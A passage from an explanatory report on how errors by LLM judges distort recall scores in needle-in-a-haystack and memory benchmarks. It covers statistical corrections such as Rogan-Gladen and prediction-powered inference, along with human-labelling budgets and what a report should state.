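Ren and colleagues corrected the resulting false positives for the six affected models and published the corrected scores. Someone running a needle test could reduce the problem beforehand by asking every model to answer in a full sentence and by listing the required details in the grading prompt.

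This leniency is the opposite of the better-known length bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* cites research in which judges tended to favour longer text. A judge of quality might reasonably mistake length for thoroughness, but thoroughness doesn't matter when checking whether a needle is present. Length had almost no effect on the judges in *Summary of a Haystack*.

To check many more answers, Ren and colleagues wrote exact rules for questions whose answers have a fixed form, such as a date, a number, or yes or no. They applied these rules to 12,234 answers and compared the results with the judge's verdicts. In 5.4% of cases the judge accepted an answer that the rules rejected, and in 1.0% it rejected an answer that the rules accepted. The average score was 42.3% with the judge and 37.8% with the rules.

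The size of the difference depended on the form of the answer. The judge accepted 12.6% of answers against the rules for questions about the order of events, often because they were nearly right, but only 1.4% for arithmetic questions. The same judge would therefore inflate scores more on a benchmark with many questions about order than on one with many arithmetic questions.

Ren and colleagues say that this leniency doesn't reorder the top of the leaderboard. The judge and the rules did put the same five models on top, but three of the judge's top ten fell out of the top ten under the rules, and the rank correlation across all the systems was only 0.78. Those three models all wrote long justifications. Either the judge was too lenient with them or the rules missed correct answers inside long replies, and someone would have to read the replies to find out which.

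Substring matching has its own length bias. Ren and colleagues warn that it favours wordy models that mention the right answer without settling on it. In their grading prompt, they therefore tell the judge to count only the last clearly stated answer, and to give zero if the reasoning repeats itself without reaching one.

Their program also sends the judge only the end of any output longer than 6,000 characters and automatically gives zero to answers of more than 500 words. These limits stop models from earning credit by rambling, but they can also give zero to correct answers that are too long. Ideally, a recall score should count those answers, with their length reported separately.

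### Hedging, refusals and formatting

Lee and colleagues cite research showing that judges favour well-formatted answers and those without expressions of uncertainty. In a needle test, the answer "I think the text recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day" contains the planted fact with or without "I think". If the judge rejects the hedged version, a model that hedges gets a lower recall score than one that reports the same facts without hedging.

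The *MEMLENS* prompt has sensible rules for hesitation and refusal. If a response contains both hesitation and a clear answer, the judge should grade the clear answer. If the model first refuses and then guesses, the judge should grade its final answer.

Hedging causes the opposite error on questions the text doesn't answer, because the model is supposed to refuse. The Qwen judge counted ten vague hedges as refusals, although nine of them came from runs that Ren and colleagues later replaced. In the new runs, searching for a fixed refusal phrase agreed with the human consensus 95.9% of the time. A tester can tell the model exactly what to say when it finds no answer, which makes a judge almost unnecessary for these questions.

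A tester can measure these effects by rewriting correct answers in several styles, for example with a hedge, as a bulleted list or with a long introduction. Every version contains the fact, so any change in the acceptance rate beyond the judge's normal variation must come from the style. The tester should also rewrite wrong answers in these ways, because a confident tone could make a judge accept an answer that lacks the fact.

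### When the reference contradicts the judge's knowledge

When a needle is false or strange, a judge that relies on its own knowledge may reject an answer that faithfully repeats it, or accept a true answer that the tester never planted. The Mistral judge in the Inspect Evals test, for example, rejected correct answers about a band playing on the Moon.

Lee and colleagues measured both mistakes using ordinary quiz questions, not needle-in-a-haystack tests. For each question, they kept the true reference and created a false one. For a question about how many University of California schools there are, the true reference is 10 and the false one is 126. GPT-4o then wrote one answer to match each reference. With either reference, the judge should accept only the matching answer.

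Some false references were random answers of the same type, such as a different number or person. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland. The table shows how often five of the 13 judges accepted answers when the false reference was random:

| Judge | Matches false reference, general questions | Matches false reference, science | True but contradicts reference, general questions | True but contradicts reference, science |
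|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 14.0% | 8.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 32.1% | 8.2% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 30.3% | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 96.2% | 92.7% | 29.3% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| **Ideal judge** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o accepted 94.5% of matching answers on general questions when the reference was true, but it rejected most answers that matched a false reference. It did better when the false reference was plausible, accepting 71.2% of matching answers on general questions and 60.5% on science questions.

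The small Qwen model rarely rejected a matching answer, but it accepted about three-quarters of the true science answers that contradicted the reference. In a needle test, this error would reward a tested model for ignoring the haystack and answering from memory. GPT-5 followed the reference far more reliably than GPT-4o, but still accepted 7% to 8% of these answers.

Some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family, so size alone didn't solve the problem. The cause seems to be the conflict between the false reference and what the judge knows. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, its accuracy was nearly the same as with the true reference. The judges were also more accurate with false references on questions about fast-changing facts, where their knowledge was probably less firm.

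Changing the prompt helped only partly. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 48.7 percentage points lower with random false references than with true ones. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced this gap to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason first increased the gap to 66.2. With plausible false references, reasoning first reduced the gap from 22.0 points to 17.8.

Lee and colleagues then read 50 cases where the reference was a random false answer and reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge had overruled the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference was Bing Russell. The answer also named Bing Russell, but the judge marked it incorrect because the real enemy is Shere Khan.

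These prompts asked the judge whether an answer was correct, which encourages it to use what it learned in training. The experiment didn't test prompts that ask only whether the answer contains a given statement. Those might cause less conflict, because the judge can answer yes without treating the statement as true.

### How invented names help

Planting facts about invented people and places should reduce the risk, because the judge has no prior knowledge of them that a planted fact could contradict. Lee and colleagues' results support this indirectly. Judges lost much more accuracy when the false reference named a famous person, such as Elizabeth II or Dwayne Johnson, than when it named an obscure one.

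No judge has learned what visitors to Thornfield Hollow should do, so nothing it learned contradicts the advice in Machlab and Battle's needle. Thornfield Hollow also has no real attractions that a judge could accept as a substitute, whereas with a needle about San Francisco, a judge might accept an answer that recommends the Golden Gate Bridge.

A needle with an invented name can still conflict with the judge's beliefs if the rest of the statement is impossible, as with "Virtual Rocket Band" on the Moon. A better needle would be that the band was the first to play at an invented village hall. If the tester needs a false statement about the real world, the grading prompt should state that the reference may be fictional and that the judge must not correct it. In that case, any trial of the judge should include some answers that are true in the real world but contradict the needle.

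## How do judge errors distort the recall score, and can they be corrected?

Judge errors usually make a high recall score too low and a low one too high. A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the score with one line of arithmetic. But both rates have to come from answers that people have labelled, and a small set of labels can leave the corrected score quite uncertain.

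### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let p be the share of answers that really contain the planted fact. The judge correctly accepts most of these, and it also wrongly accepts some of the answers that lack the fact. The share it accepts in total is

observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95, the rates from the *LazyMem* audit of LongMemEval answers. The table applies these rates to 10,000 answers in two kinds of test: an ordinary needle test of a strong model, and a leak test, which checks whether a model reveals a fact it should withhold.

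| | Needle test | Leak test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that contain the fact | 9,900 | 100 |
| Correctly accepted | 9,702 | 98 |
| Wrongly accepted | 5 | 495 |
| **True rate** | 99% | 1% |
| **Observed rate** | 97.1% | 5.9% |

In the needle test, the apparent failure rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%. About two-thirds of the apparent failures contain the fact. In the leak test, the apparent leak rate is six times the true rate, and five out of six apparent leaks are false alarms.

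The two kinds of error cancel at one particular true rate, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give as

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

For this judge, the balance point, where the two kinds of error cancel out, is 0.05/0.07, or 71%. Scores above that come out too low, and scores below it come out too high. With the one-sided errors that *LazyMem* found on LoCoMo, the balance point is below 1%, so nearly every score would be too low.

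### Reversing the distortion

Solving the first formula for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the needle test above, the correction gives (0.9707 − 0.05) / 0.93 = 0.99.

The denominator is called Youden's J. If J is zero, the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information and the formula has no solution. If J is small, the formula magnifies every error in its inputs. A one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 1.1-point error in the corrected rate when J is 0.93, and a five-point error when J is 0.2.

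The formula can also return an impossible rate. If the judge had accepted only 3% of the answers in the leak test, the corrected rate would be −2.2%. A tester can report this as zero but should also check the specificity estimate, because a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of fact-free answers should rarely accept only 3% overall.

### When the error rates differ between models

If the judge's error rates are the same for two models, its errors narrow the gap between their recall scores but don't change their order. If the error rates differ, the order can reverse. In the example below, model A copies the needle and model B paraphrases it, so the judge misses more of B's correct answers. The judge's specificity is 0.95 for both models.

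| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Observed rate | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Corrected with the average sensitivity | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Using one average sensitivity for both models leaves them in the wrong order and slightly widens the gap. The correction works only with a separate rate for each model, which requires labelling answers from both.

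Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. With separate rates for each model, the same formula gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to be useful. An error this large is unlikely in a needle test, because Mistral Large was a very poor judge of these answers, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

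A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank two models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with agreement r can misstate a score by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 95% agreement, two models almost ten points apart could therefore change places, though only in the worst case, where every error raises one model's score or lowers the other's. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that in simulated comparisons with no true difference, raw verdicts often produced a statistically significant one. In one setting with a kappa of 0.81, this happened about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

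### Correcting a score from AMA-Bench

*AMA-Bench* publishes enough detail for a reader to correct one of its scores. The judge was Qwen3-32B. At least two people independently labelled 300 of GPT-5.2's answers, 50 from each of six kinds of agent task:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 190 | 7 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 15 | 88 |

Sensitivity is 190/205, or 92.7%, and specificity is 88/95, or 92.6%, so J is 0.853. GPT-5.2's published score is 72.26%, and the correction gives

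(0.7226 − 0.0737) / 0.853 = 0.761

The corrected score is about 76%, nearly four points higher than the published one.

The other scores are harder to correct because all the labelled answers came from GPT-5.2. The paper also compares memory systems that ran on Qwen3-32B, the same model as the judge, and nobody checked whether the judge's error rates hold for these systems' answers. One of them, Mem1, scored 12.3%. Correcting that score with the judge's error rates on GPT-5.2's answers would lower it to 5.8%. If the judge wrongly accepted only 2% of Mem1's bad answers, instead of 7.4%, the corrected score would be 11.3%.

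### How certain is the corrected score?

A judge that correctly rejects 50 out of 50 answers lacking the fact could still have a false positive rate of about 6% (3/50), so an observed leak rate of 5.9% would be consistent with no leaks at all. To show that the false positive rate is below 0.5%, a tester would need the judge to reject about 600 such answers without a mistake.

Arawjo warns against treating perfect agreement on a small sample as proof of a perfect judge. One workaround is to add, for each model, two invented answers to the labelled set, one false positive and one false negative, and disclose them.

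The corrected score inherits uncertainty from both the test and the labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues combine them in one standard error:

SE = √( observed(1 − observed)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ) / J

Here n is the number of answers the judge graded, m₀ is the number of labelled answers that lack the fact, and m₁ is the number that contain it. The 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × SE. The small-sample version first adds one success and one failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the test results.

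For GPT-5.2, the interval runs from 72.0% to 80.4% if n is 2,496, the number of questions in the benchmark's real-world part. The 300 labels account for about three-quarters of the variance, so grading more answers with the judge would barely narrow the interval. The interval just includes the published 72.26%, so although the labels suggest that the judge was too strict, they don't prove that the published score is wrong.

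Choosing which kind of answer to label can narrow the interval at no extra cost. When both rates are close to 1, Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend labelling in the ratio

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/observed − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the needle test with a true rate of 99%, this means about 21 answers that contain the fact for each one that lacks it. For the leak test, it means about 25 that lack the fact for each one that contains it. A tester can collect fact-free answers by running the tested model on a haystack without the needle. But many of these answers will probably be refusals, which are easier to judge than wrong guesses, so the specificity would look too high.

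### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a way of combining a few human labels with many machine predictions. It measures the judge's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity:

estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (human − judge) over the labelled answers

For GPT-5.2, people accepted 205 of the 300 labelled answers and the judge accepted 197. Adding the difference of 2.7 percentage points raises the score from 72.3% to 74.9%. The method also works on graded scales, because it needs only the difference between two numbers.

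If the judge is poor, this estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids the problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average over the labelled ones)

The formula sets λ to minimise the variance. If the judge's verdicts are uninformative, λ falls to about zero and only the human labels count. For GPT-5.2 it is about 0.73. These are the results of each method, calculated from the published counts:

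| Method | GPT-5.2's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.3% | 70.5–74.0% |
| 300 human labels alone | 68.3% | 63.1–73.6% |
| Rogan and Gladen | 76.1% | 72.0–80.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 74.9% | 71.4–78.4% |
| Tuned version | 73.2% | 69.9–76.4% |

The judge-only interval is the narrowest because it ignores the judge's errors. The three corrected scores differ because the labelled answers aren't quite representative of the full set. The judge accepted 65.7% of the labelled answers but 72.3% of all answers, so the labelled set probably contained too large a share of bad answers. Chance may be one reason. Another is that the researchers took 50 answers from each kind of task, although some kinds have many more questions than others.

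Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction when the labelled answers are a random sample of the test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that when the share of good answers differs between the labelled set and the test, prediction-powered inference becomes biased, but Rogan and Gladen's correction does not as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. So 76.1% is the better estimate here if the judge was about equally accurate on all six kinds of task. A tester who can still choose which answers to label should label a random sample of each model's answers and use the tuned method.

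Tests with many planted facts need an extra step, because people label individual facts but the score is for a whole answer. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to a similar mismatch in search, where people label documents but the score is for a query.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that a combined design is worth as

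effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels/total))

For GPT-5.2's answers, ρ² is 0.70, so combining the 300 labels with the judge's verdicts gives an estimate about as precise as 780 labels would give alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and labels for at least 30 randomly chosen answers per model, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

The same judge can pass this threshold on one test and fail it on another. Here is the judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95 again:

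| True rate | Verdicts right | ρ² | Most that each label can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.15 | 1.2 labels |
| 50% | 96.5% | 0.87 | 7.4 labels |
| 99% | 98.0% | 0.30 | 1.4 labels |

The judge is very useful when the tested model finds about half the needles. When almost all answers are good or almost all are bad, the judge's errors outnumber the rare cases to be counted, by about two to one in the needle test and five to one in the leak test. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The last row meets this condition, because the model returns the fact more often than the judge gives the right verdict.

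A tester can also work out in advance how many human labels are needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives an example where ρ² is 0.7 and the study needs the precision that 200 human labels alone would give. If the judge grades 2,000 answers, 65 human labels are enough. Even with unlimited judging the study would need 60, so grading more than 2,000 answers would save at most five human labels.

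Kim also recommends labelling more of the answers on which the judge is less reliable, with known sampling probabilities so that the analysis can weight them correctly. This suits a leak test particularly well. People could read all 593 answers that the judge accepted, which would remove the 495 false alarms. They could also read a random sample of the 9,407 answers it rejected to look for missed leaks.

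### Which errors other remedies remove

Statistical correction fixes the average score but leaves each wrong verdict in place. The alternatives try to improve the verdicts themselves:

| Remedy | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | Verdicts that vary by chance | Consistent mistakes |
| Panel of judges | Mistakes particular to one judge | Mistakes the judges share |
| Stronger judge | Often both kinds of mistake | An unknown error rate |
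| Trained judge | Mistakes like those in its training examples | Mistakes on unfamiliar answers |
| Human review of disputed answers | Mistakes in the answers people read | Mistakes on which the judges agree |

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls can make a consistent mistake slightly worse. If a judge wrongly rejects a certain paraphrase 90% of the time, a vote of three calls raises this to 97.2%, though it would reduce a 10% error rate to 2.8%. Repeated calls are still useful when verdicts are unstable. In one experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), judges picked the better of two answers, and for 43% of the pairs the preference for one answer was between 20% and 80%, so a single call could easily have picked either answer.

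To measure how much shared mistakes weaken a panel, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, making the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92% for the average judge of the three. These judges were also choosing the better of two answers, and giving them a reference might change how often their errors coincide.

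Using a stronger judge is the simplest improvement, but the tester has to measure its error rates again, which they can do by having it grade the same human-labeled answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that, in a ranking task, correcting a cheap judge cost less than using a frontier one for most levels of accuracy, although only the frontier judge found all the top items.

Trained judges can be small and accurate, as the one in Sequential-NIAH was on edited lists. A judge's error rates have to be measured on examples that weren't used to train it or adjust its grading prompt. Arawjo compares reusing the same examples to p-hacking.

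Human review of disputed answers corrects the judge's verdicts on those answers, but it doesn't make the overall score unbiased. Disputed answers are also harder than average, so they are a poor sample for estimating the judge's error rates. A tester who reviews them should also review a random sample of the undisputed answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that continued human labelling is needed even when the judge is highly accurate.

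### What a report must state

Few papers give readers enough information to correct a score. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. For a yes-or-no judge, a report should state:

- the number of answers graded and accepted for each tested model, and whether the published score is raw or corrected
- the four counts of true and false positives and negatives, separately for each model
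- how the testers chose the answers for labelling, how many people labelled them, and how they settled disagreements
- the judge's exact version, its settings and the full grading prompt
- whether anyone used the labelled answers to train the judge or adjust its prompt
- how the program counted unreadable or missing verdicts

The four counts are much more useful than an accuracy figure, which doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. The *AMA-Bench* judge was 92.67% accurate on 300 answers, so it made 22 mistakes. If all 22 were false negatives, GPT-5.2's corrected score would be about 80%, and if all were false positives, it would be about 65%.

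Fiedler also asks researchers to report confidence intervals, state which sources of uncertainty the intervals include, and report the difference in J between the models being compared. If that difference is clearly not zero, the models need separate corrections. If J is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of picking the method that gives the most favourable result.
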